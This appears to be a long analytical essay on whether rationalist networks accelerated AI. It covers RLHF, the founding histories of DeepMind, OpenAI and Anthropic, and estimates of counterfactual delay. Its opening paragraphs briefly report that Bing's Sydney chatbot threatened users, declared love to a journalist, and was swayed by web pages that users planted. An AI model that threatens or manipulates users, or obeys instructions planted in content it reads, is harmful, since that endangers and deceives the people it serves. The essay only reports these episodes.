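In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney. It threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Gwern inferred from its behaviour that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence for his view, since Microsoft seemed to have tried the next best method and got a product he called "economically unviable".

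This evidence is weaker than it looks. Gwern's view was an inference, not something Microsoft had announced. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, since it ran on an early version of GPT-4 and could search the web, where users planted pages to influence it. One reply to Habryka pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges, which prevented much of the worst behaviour. This was the sort of makeshift fix Christiano had in mind, although it made the product worse.

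### What other labs did next

Meta provided two better tests in 2023. In May its researchers, with colleagues at several universities, trained a LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, without reinforcement learning. Judges rated its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, and GPT-4's 43% of the time. This strongly supports Christiano's claim that supervised training can produce good answers. But by then developers already knew what a good chatbot looked like, and 1,000 examples may not teach a model how to behave when people try to provoke it.

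Two months later Meta released Llama 2, which it had trained with RLHF on more than a million comparisons. Its developers wrote that many of them had at first preferred supervised training, because reinforcement learning had a reputation for being unstable, but that reinforcement learning proved highly effective. So a lab without rationalist ties might well have started with supervised training, as Christiano supposed, and would have had a somewhat worse chatbot until it tried a better method.

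Researchers at Stanford also published a simpler method, *direct preference optimisation*, in May 2023. It uses the same human comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Instead, it adjusts the language model directly to make each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta used this method for Llama 3.1, so the elaborate third step of RLHF wasn't essential. But the Stanford group derived the method mathematically from RLHF, so we can't count it as an independent discovery, and it might have taken longer to find if RLHF hadn't existed.

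Training on checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, removes the human judges. Reinforcement learning with automatic scores is older than RLHF, and researchers would surely have tried it on language models eventually. But RLHF had already given labs the software and experience to run reinforcement learning on large language models, which may have led them to try automatic scores sooner. Training on mathematics scores also doesn't make a chatbot clear or polite. DeepSeek's first version, trained only on checkable answers, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, the company added written examples and human preferences.

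Christiano's account of the average answer has held up better than Habryka's, but Habryka seems right that human feedback is especially useful for preventing bad answers. If nobody had developed RLHF by 2022, a company could still have released a popular chatbot using supervised training, though a cautious company might have waited longer.

### Nobody saw it coming

Christiano thought ChatGPT mattered because it closed a gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. He expected that something else would have closed the gap soon, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT's release brought the public excitement forward by at most 15 weeks, though it could still have affected the race in other ways.

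Gwern is less sure that the next model would have been enough. In 2022 he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later added a note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in which he called this his most important wrong prediction and compared ChatGPT to Sputnik. He wrote that "no one inside or outside OpenAI" had realised how popular a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient website would become. He thought it might instead have taken GPT-4, or the personality of Claude 3, which Anthropic released 15 months after ChatGPT.

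The timing of the boom was therefore partly luck. OpenAI had no special insight that a chatbot would be popular in November 2022, and the public had shown much less interest in Meta's BlenderBot. ChatGPT could have had a modest reception, or a rival could have started the boom first. Character.AI, for example, had opened to the public that September without Christiano's team or its research programme behind it.

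## Whether DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic needed their rationalist ties

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a documented tie to rationalist networks, unlike Character.AI. Lawsuits have made many of the OpenAI founders' private emails public, which makes it easier than usual to tell how much the tie mattered there.

### DeepMind looks for a backer

Demis Hassabis didn't get his ambition from rationalists. He was a chess prodigy who designed video games as a teenager and later founded a games studio. *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that programming game characters convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI. He took a doctorate in neuroscience to look for an approach that might. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd".

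Of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg was the one who knew the small circle around Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. He also popularised the term AGI. But he told TIME that after reading Kurzweil, while working as a software engineer, he had put the odds of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute about what to do. As Legg understood it, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could be safe. In 2009 Legg wrote that relying on a single project was almost certain to fail, and proposed a sort of venture capital company that would back several promising AGI teams.

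Without the rationalist community, Legg and Hassabis would very probably still have wanted to build AGI, but they needed money. Legg recalls that many people found such ideas "completely bonkers", and Hassabis told the journalist Cade Metz that he needed a backer "crazy enough to fund an AGI company". They looked for one at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky's institute had started in 2006. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that Hassabis spoke there in August 2010, in San Francisco, about different approaches to building AGI. Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to Thiel, whose fund then invested about $2.25 million.

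Hassabis could easily have met Thiel without the introduction. Both founders were speaking at a conference that Thiel had helped to start, and in Metz's account Hassabis had planned his approach and won Thiel's attention by talking about chess. The conference would have been harder to replace, because without Yudkowsky there would have been no Singularity Institute to organise it. Thiel might also not have been interested in AGI at all. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes how Thiel supported Yudkowsky's institute for years before he met Hassabis. But Thiel also funded research into ageing and plans for floating cities, so he didn't need Yudkowsky to interest him in strange projects.

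### Was anyone else likely to pay in 2010?

The funding of similar companies suggests that DeepMind had few alternative investors. Vicarious, a Californian start-up founded in 2010, also hoped to reach human-level AI by learning from the brain. Like DeepMind, it got early money from Thiel's fund, and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation led its $15 million round in 2012. The two start-ups therefore relied on much the same small group of rich people. Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from the PalmPilot, is a partial exception. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build machines on the brain's principles, with no evident help from rationalists. But he was pursuing his own theory, not looking for start-ups like DeepMind to fund.

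DeepMind's other well-known investors included Elon Musk and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong tycoon Li Ka-shing and has no obvious rationalist ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested. He has said that his fund took no part in the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting the occasional suggestion that he and Thiel had launched DeepMind together.

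The odds of finding a backer improved soon after 2010. In Mallaby's account, Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would have funded it, and by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. AlexNet and the auction for Hinton's company came at around the same time. If Hassabis and Legg had failed to find a backer in San Francisco, they would have had a much better chance two or three years later. It might still have been difficult, since Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California even after Thiel had invested.

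Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, boasted about it to Larry Page, and Google became interested. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis declined because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. Hassabis made $136 million and kept the lab in London, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

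By 2014, large companies would pay nearly 300 times Thiel's first investment for a lab that openly aimed at AGI. They might not have paid anything in 2010, when there was no team to buy and no program that had taught itself to play Atari games. But Facebook's offer shows that a buyer didn't have to share the founders' beliefs. Zuckerberg apparently saw AI as one promising technology among several, yet he was willing to pay more than the company that shared those beliefs.

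DeepMind beat a champion at Go in March 2016. If it had started in 2013, it would probably have done so later, but others were also working on the problem. Two researchers in Edinburgh published a neural network that predicted experts' Go moves in December 2014, at about the same time as DeepMind and Google Brain published theirs, and Facebook had its own neural Go program by the end of 2015. GPT-3 didn't depend on Go. So the rationalist tie was close to necessary for a London AGI lab in 2010 but only helpful for one a few years later. DeepMind may have influenced language models most by frightening the people who went on to start OpenAI.

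### What OpenAI's founders were afraid of

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 through Thiel's circle, and Hassabis told him that AI could endanger humanity. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended the same book, which draws on Yudkowsky's work. He also thanked several people for reading drafts of his posts, including Dario Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. This may be the best-documented route from rationalist networks to a founder's opinions.

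On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and suggested a board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz, and Musk agreed to all of it.

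Altman's fear was probably sincere. He was asking for help from Elon Musk, who was rich and publicly afraid of AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But he had already written much the same thing on his blog, and no one in 2015 was writing with a trial in mind.

His argument requires the beliefs that powerful AI is coming, that it matters enormously who builds it, and that Google is likely to get there first. Rationalist networks had done a lot to spread the first two. The third came from Google's hiring and its purchase of DeepMind, and the founders seem to have greatly overestimated how close Google was. Musk guessed in a February 2016 email, released by OpenAI (2024), that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Founding a lab in the mistaken belief that a rival is close to building powerful AI can start a race.

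### Rivalry with Google

Musk gave a different account in court. He sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. At the trial in April 2026, he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He recalled asking himself what the opposite of Google would be and deciding it was an open-source nonprofit (Dawn, 2026, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

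This story suited his lawsuit, which depended on OpenAI having been a charity from the start. After two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and it didn't rule on whether the story was true. Musk testified that the quarrel happened in 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013, which would make the quarrel a poor explanation for a lab that began two years later.

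Rivalry with Google and fear of AI are hard to separate here, since Musk and Page were arguing about whether machines might replace humanity. But much of what Musk wrote at the time was about power. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his concern about Hassabis but didn't want a structure that could make Musk the dictator either.

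People can object to one company controlling AI without having read Bostrom. Musk repeatedly tried to control an AI lab himself. He tried to buy DeepMind before Google did, demanded a majority of a planned for-profit OpenAI in 2017, and founded xAI in 2023. He might well have started a lab eventually without help from rationalists, though it would more likely have been an ordinary company.

It is less clear that he or Altman would have done so by 2015. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Musk at the trial that AGI's potential value gives companies an enormous incentive to be first, according to Local News Matters. That is plainly true now, but in 2015 Altman and Musk were asking for donations, not investments, which suggests they didn't expect many investors to see AGI that way yet.

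### Hiring mainstream researchers

OpenAI's founders needed people who could train neural networks, and most of those people worked in mainstream deep learning. On launch day, December 11, 2015, Musk congratulated a team that included Sutskever from Google, Andrej Karpathy from Stanford, John Schulman from Berkeley and Diederik Kingma from Amsterdam. Musk and Brockman each testified to having recruited Sutskever, and neither mentioned rationalists in his account of it. Musk said that Page never spoke to him again, while Brockman said that Sutskever repeatedly committed and then wavered until a last-minute text message settled it.

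Idealism helped OpenAI recruit its founding team with less money than it would otherwise have needed. It first offered members of the team $175,000 salaries. According to Brockman, one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the whole team, he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, but he also reported that the recruits felt they had "do the right thing" on their side.

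The ideals OpenAI offered recruits were mostly not about extinction. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company. A researcher could join because OpenAI promised to publish its work and didn't sell advertisements. Some rationalists disliked the promise of openness. In January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk an essay from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, which argued that giving everyone powerful AI could be very dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

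Rationalist beliefs about AI later became more common at OpenAI. Hagey reports that at a dinner in November 2023, Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the company's staff to believe in the danger of AI. Thiel was surely exaggerating, but his complaint fits the New York Times' description of AI company staff who credit Yudkowsky with their choice of career.

OpenAI's founders also didn't learn from rationalists how much computing they would need. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that key ideas were missing and that huge clusters of computers were "very worth getting" but less important. By July 2017, after OpenAI had begun training a program to play the video game Dota 2, he was writing that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI if computers were too slow. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and FAIR 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He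 wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. This reasoning led OpenAI to set up a for-profit arm and then to take money from Microsoft.

OpenAI probably would not have started as a nonprofit in 2015 without the fear of AI that Altman and Musk got partly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. That fear also helped somewhat with recruiting, but it had little effect on OpenAI's technical direction in the first two years, when the founders expected more from games and robots than from language.

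### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came in March 2017, fifteen months after the company launched, though critics often cite it as if effective altruists had founded OpenAI. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years and gave Open Philanthropy no shares, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that the main benefit it hoped for was influence on OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, not extra funding for OpenAI. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

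The grant was still large for OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million that year, so the grant could cover about a third of its budget. The 5,000 GPUs in Sutskever's plan would have cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. In total, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI figures in Fortune (2024). If those figures include the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied up to about a fifth of the donations.

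Without the grant, OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere. In 2015 Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, so as not to sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. At first, then, he might have made up most of the missing money. His promise was worth much less after he left the board in February 2018. But OpenAI's leaders were already discussing a for-profit structure a few months after the grant, and with less money they could have turned to investors sooner. Microsoft's investment in 2019 was more than thirty times the size of the grant.

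The money therefore seems helpful but not decisive. The endorsement may have mattered more, because having Karnofsky on the board made people who worried about AI see OpenAI as a good place to work.

### What Anthropic added

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Many of its early staff had ties to effective altruism, as did important early investors, including Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

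Anthropic probably wouldn't exist without rationalist networks, because its founders left OpenAI largely over how it was handling safety and commercial pressure. But they had already trained GPT-3, and if they hadn't founded a company, most of them would presumably have kept training large models at OpenAI or elsewhere. The separate effect of founding Anthropic was therefore to put these people in a rival company rather than an existing one.

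Anthropic's split from OpenAI could have either slowed AI development or sped it up in the first two years. OpenAI lost much of the team behind GPT-3, and Anthropic had to rebuild tools that its founders had left behind, which may have slowed both companies. But competition had the opposite effect. Mallaby writes that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. If he is right, Anthropic helped to start the chatbot boom before it had released anything to the public, though if Christiano is right about GPT-4, the boom started only a few months earlier than it otherwise would have.

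Since then, Anthropic has also attracted money that might not have gone to another AGI lab. In 2023, for example, Amazon had no leading model of its own and agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon would surely have spent heavily on AI anyway, but perhaps more on data centres for its customers and less on one company's attempt to build the most capable model possible.

Anthropic's defenders often say that we should compare our world with one in which OpenAI and Google lead, not with one in which nobody builds frontier AI. This is also the right comparison for judging how Anthropic affected the timing of frontier AI. By 2023 Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies were all trying to catch OpenAI, and one more competitor probably made less difference than the first had. Still, Anthropic now has the highest-scoring public model, so it is more than another follower. It seems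 likely to have sped up the race somewhat since 2021, but it can't have affected when GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

### Three labs that depended on one another

Each lab helped bring about the next, so removing one tie at a time makes each tie look more replaceable than it was. Thiel's money kept DeepMind going until Google bought it. That purchase gave Altman and Musk a reason to start OpenAI as a rival to Google. OpenAI then trained Anthropic's founders, whose objections to OpenAI led them to start their own lab.

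Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, but his attempt to secure oversight of Google's AI contributed directly to the creation of a competitor, OpenAI. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he asked for a committee to make sure the company used AI safely, and he invited Musk to join it. Musk hosted a meeting at SpaceX in 2015, which the investor Reid Hoffman also attended, and within months both men were backing OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis believed they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard against him.

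Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Google Brain, Hinton and more GPUs than anyone. Altman might still have worried about Google. But Musk sounds most frightened in his emails about DeepMind, and Google Brain, which was improving Google Translate, would probably have frightened him less. He might also have become interested in AI later, since Hassabis was one of the first people to warn him about it.

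The chance that something like OpenAI would have arisen without rationalist networks depends partly on whether something like DeepMind would have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without those networks there is a 40% chance that something like DeepMind exists by 2013. If it does, there is a 50% chance that somebody starts something like OpenAI by 2018, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. Someone who assumes that DeepMind would have existed anyway will put the chance of a replacement for OpenAI at 50%, but the overall chance in this example is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%.

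Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The history he recounts makes this easier to believe about the 2020s, when dozens of companies had seen from a successful chatbot what they could gain, than about 2015. The earlier race began among a handful of people who had met through one another, shared an unusual belief about AGI, and didn't trust each other to build it.

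## Estimates of the delay in months and years

If nobody had started OpenAI in 2015, another company might have done similar work anywhere from a few months to many years later. A few people have estimated such delays. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. At the other extreme, a LessWrong commenter had thought people put the rationalists' total effect at 10 to 40 years, and was surprised to learn in 2023 that they meant only about five.

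Many of the numbers come from comments on two LessWrong posts from the spring of 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka called the community's effect on timelines "quite large" but gave no figure. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, the AI safety researcher Critch (2023) asked for "less vilification of OpenAI". He thought OpenAI had reduced the danger overall, mainly by releasing useful but visibly flawed products that let the public discuss AI's risks in concrete terms. Some commenters replied that OpenAI had also taken away time that safety researchers needed, and tried to estimate how much.

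The table starts with the smallest changes to history and ends with the largest.

| Who and when | What they imagine away | Milestone | Delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks | it raised investment only slightly |
| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks | the new money went more directly towards AGI |
| Commenter on Critch's post, 2023 | the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | similar releases by Google and others | about 6 months | rivals were nearly ready |
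| Commenter in another discussion, 2023 | Anthropic | AGI | 3–5 months | competition made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner |
| Gwern's critic, 2020 | OpenAI's belief in scaling | models like GPT-3 | a handful of years at most | others would have scaled up one paper at a time |
| Second commenter on Critch's post, 2023 | OpenAI | something like ChatGPT | 3–7 years | few others would have bet on GPT-3 and RLHF |
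| Commenter on Manheim's post, 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | the state of AI in 2025 | 6–12 months | the ideas were already widespread |
| Commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | rationalist influence on the labs | AGI | under 4 years, even after a 10-year head start | late starters would have had better hardware |
| Second commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | the same | presumably AGI | about 5 years on average | none given |
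| Third commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | the same | AGI | 3% chance of more than 10 years | cheaper chips would have tempted somebody to try |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The estimates of six months and three to seven years could both be right, because the two commenters on Critch's post were answering different questions. The first imagined that OpenAI had not released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Everyone would still have read the GPT-3 paper, and Google would still have had LaMDA and PaLM. The second imagined that OpenAI had never made its bets. Google could have been six months from releasing a chatbot in late 2022 and still have needed several years to get that far without GPT-3.

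The second commenter thought the two decisions that mattered most were to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and to invest in RLHF. Few organisations could have done either, and even fewer would have tried soon. The commenter chose ChatGPT as the milestone because that was when the world noticed what AI could do. After that, bigger language models were an obvious thing to try, and the commenter expected one as good as GPT-4 within three years.

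The lower end of that range is easier to defend than the upper end. The growth of Microsoft's and Nvidia's language models before GPT-3 suggests a delay of one and a half to three years for a model of GPT-3's size. A company would then have had to turn the model into a chatbot and be willing to release it, which could plausibly bring the total to three or four years. A seven-year delay would have required several rich companies to stop enlarging their models for a long time. This is possible, especially since a world without OpenAI would also lack GPT-2, which Nvidia copied.

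A delay to ChatGPT might not delay AGI by the same amount. The first commenter on the Lightcone post thought most of the delay would disappear. The commenter, who had done "somewhat fringe AI stuff" as a hobby before turning to safety research, expected that similar hobbyists would have noticed the benefits of scale once powerful gaming cards were cheap enough. Someone would then have convinced investors, and progress would have been even more startling than it actually was. Four years would also have allowed for one or two extra generations of chips. The commenter expected less catching up if a surprisingly large part of progress had come from ideas that people had to discover in order.

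If less than four years of a ten-year head start remain, the remaining share is less than 40%. Applying that share to a delay of three to seven years for ChatGPT gives a delay to AGI of less than about one to three years. This is fairly close to the estimate in the comment on Manheim's post, although the two commenters disagree about how long the head start was. In Manheim's own story, the gap also shrinks, from about three years at GPT-3.5 to about one year by 2028.

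One reply on Critch's post took the opposite view, that language models probably arrive a fairly predictable number of years before AGI because they are impressive and useful enough to attract the money and people that produce it. If so, a world that gets ChatGPT five years late also gets AGI about five years late. Much of the disagreement about how long AGI would be delayed therefore depends on how quickly a late starter can catch up. People who agree about OpenAI's importance in 2020 can still differ by years about when AGI would arrive.

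People also use different kinds of average. The commenter who said five years meant the expected delay, which takes unlikely but very long delays into account. If there is a 90% chance that the delay is 2.2 years and a 10% chance that it is 30 years, the expected delay is about five years, although the most likely one is just over two. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore answer "five years" and "probably two".

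Some of the disagreement is real, though. The commenter who blamed Anthropic for three to five months of acceleration attributed most of it to ChatGPT and GPT-4 being released earlier. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by four weeks at most. The two estimates seem incompatible unless the earlier release of GPT-4 caused most of the acceleration. The person the commenter was addressing also disagreed with the Anthropic estimate on several points.

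### A worked example

Suppose that an eager lab pays for a large training run, and that the most anyone else would spend on a similar run is *k* times less. The others can train an equally good model once cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets have together made up a factor of *k*. Every doubling in any of the three halves what is left of the gap, so

delay in years = log₂(k) / (c + m + b)

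Here the computing a dollar buys doubles *c* times per year, the efficiency of training methods doubles *m* times, and the amount others are willing to spend doubles *b* times.

If *k* is 10, the others need about 3.3 doublings. If only chips improve, and they double in value every 2.5 years, there are 0.4 doublings a year and the delay is about 8.3 years. If the efficiency of methods also doubles every eight months, that adds 1.5 doublings a year and cuts the delay to about 1.75 years. If methods improve at half that pace, the delay is about 2.9 years.

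More recent measurements give somewhat shorter delays. Epoch AI estimates that chips provide 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, which is a doubling every 21 months. Recent estimates suggest that methods improve by roughly a factor of three a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months. To estimate *k*, we can compare GPT-3's training compute with that of three earlier models, Google's Meena and T5 and Facebook's RoBERTa. The next table gives the delay in years, assuming that nobody else's budget grows.

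| Gap in spending (*k*) | Only chips improve | Chips, and methods at half the measured rate | Chips, and methods at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Meena) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 (T5) | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 75 (RoBERTa) | 10.8 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

This is only an illustration, because a company's largest past run is a rough guide to the most it would have spent. But it does show that, if budgets stay fixed, the assumption about methods matters much more than the value of *k*. Setting *k* at 20 instead of 10 adds only about nine months to the delay in the middle column. With *k* at 10, going from no progress in methods to the full measured rate cuts the delay by almost three-quarters.

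The full rate of efficiency improvement is probably too fast for this estimate. Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the transformer, which GPT-3 already used, so a late starter couldn't have caught up with GPT-3 by switching to a transformer.

Meta's LLaMA provides a rough check on the measured rate. The version with 13 billion parameters came out 33 months after GPT-3 and beat it on most tests. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations to train, a quarter of what GPT-3 took. That is two doublings of training efficiency in 33 months, or one every 16 or 17 months, a little less than half the measured rate. The true gain was probably larger, because Meta trained a small model for a long time to make it cheap to run, and a larger model trained for less time would have reached the same quality with less training compute.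 But Meta's researchers learned from DeepMind's experiments with large models, which might have come later in a world without GPT-3.

The middle column therefore seems the most reasonable. With *k* at 10, it gives a delay of 2.4 years, within the range suggested by the growth of Microsoft's and Nvidia's models. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would not have held with a different choice of *k*.

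### The budget that nobody can measure

The table leaves out growth in budgets, which could matter more than chips or methods. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, or 1.8 doublings a year. Adding this to the middle column reduces the delay for a *k* of 10 from 2.4 years to about one year. But that growth came partly from competition with OpenAI, so we can't assume it would have happened without OpenAI's example.

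Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has described how one result can change what people are willing to spend. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he recalls that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper made him realise that a single kind of model would get better at many practical tasks just by being made bigger, so he would now know exactly how to use the extra computing power.

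If other researchers felt the same way, willingness to spend would stay low until a convincing result appeared and then jump, rather than grow by a steady percentage each year. The middle column gives the time until a company that never raises its budget can afford the run. The delay could be longer, because the company also has to think of the experiment and decide that it is worth doing. Google chose to train Meena instead, and Liang Wenfeng had the chips for about a year before he started a language model project.

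The length of this second wait depends on how many people were already thinking about the experiment. Shazeer had proposed something close to it at Google in 2018, so the wait may have been short. But it could have lasted years if Google's managers needed to see another company succeed before they took such proposals seriously.

### How far to trust the guesses

The person who estimated three to seven years called this "just my eyeballing", was not very confident in it, and asked for better-informed estimates. The commenter who blamed Anthropic described the figures as vague, and the one who said five years gave no argument. It would be unfair to treat these conversational comments as carefully worked-out forecasts, but critics of the rationalists can easily repeat such numbers until people mistake them for findings.

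The writers also knew little about what rival companies were doing. The commenter who estimated a delay of three to seven years gave Google a 50% chance of offering a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025. Google had begun letting the public use its chatbot Bard in March 2023, so the commenter presumably meant a better chatbot than Bard. Outsiders usually can't tell how close a company was to releasing a product a year before it did.

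Almost everyone who has estimated the delay has some connection to the events. Habryka, who helped build the community, writes in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that some of his gloom about it probably came from feeling alienated as his social circle became more professional. He adds that people in this position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. This admission is a reason to discount his claim a little.

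Other people have reasons to prefer low estimates. Christiano helped to develop RLHF, so a low estimate partly clears him of blame. An early investor in Anthropic, who plans to spend the profits on AI safety, has responded to critics by arguing that venture capitalists would have funded the company in most alternative histories. This may well be right, since Anthropic's founders had already trained GPT-3, but it is also what we'd expect an investor to believe.

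Pride can bias an estimate in either direction. A person may like to think that a small group of friends changed history, even for the worse, or that the group's good work outweighed the harm. The commenter who had expected 10 to 40 years would not have given up LessWrong's entire history, including its account of the alignment problem, to get five years back. They guessed that without the site, people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem.

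The estimates are also not independent. Most of the writers read the same website, replied to each other and took their dates from the same few products. Nearly all wrote after ChatGPT became hugely popular, when it was easy to see the path from GPT-2 to ChatGPT as a series of crucial decisions. Gwern's critic is a useful exception, having written in 2020, before anybody knew how popular chatbots would be.

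Nobody can check these estimates directly, but company records could narrow the range. The most useful would be plans and budget requests that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia drew up before May 2020. If one of these companies had already approved funding for a general language model with 100 billion parameters, a delay of more than a year or so would be hard to believe. If managers had repeatedly turned down such requests, the longer estimates would be much more plausible.
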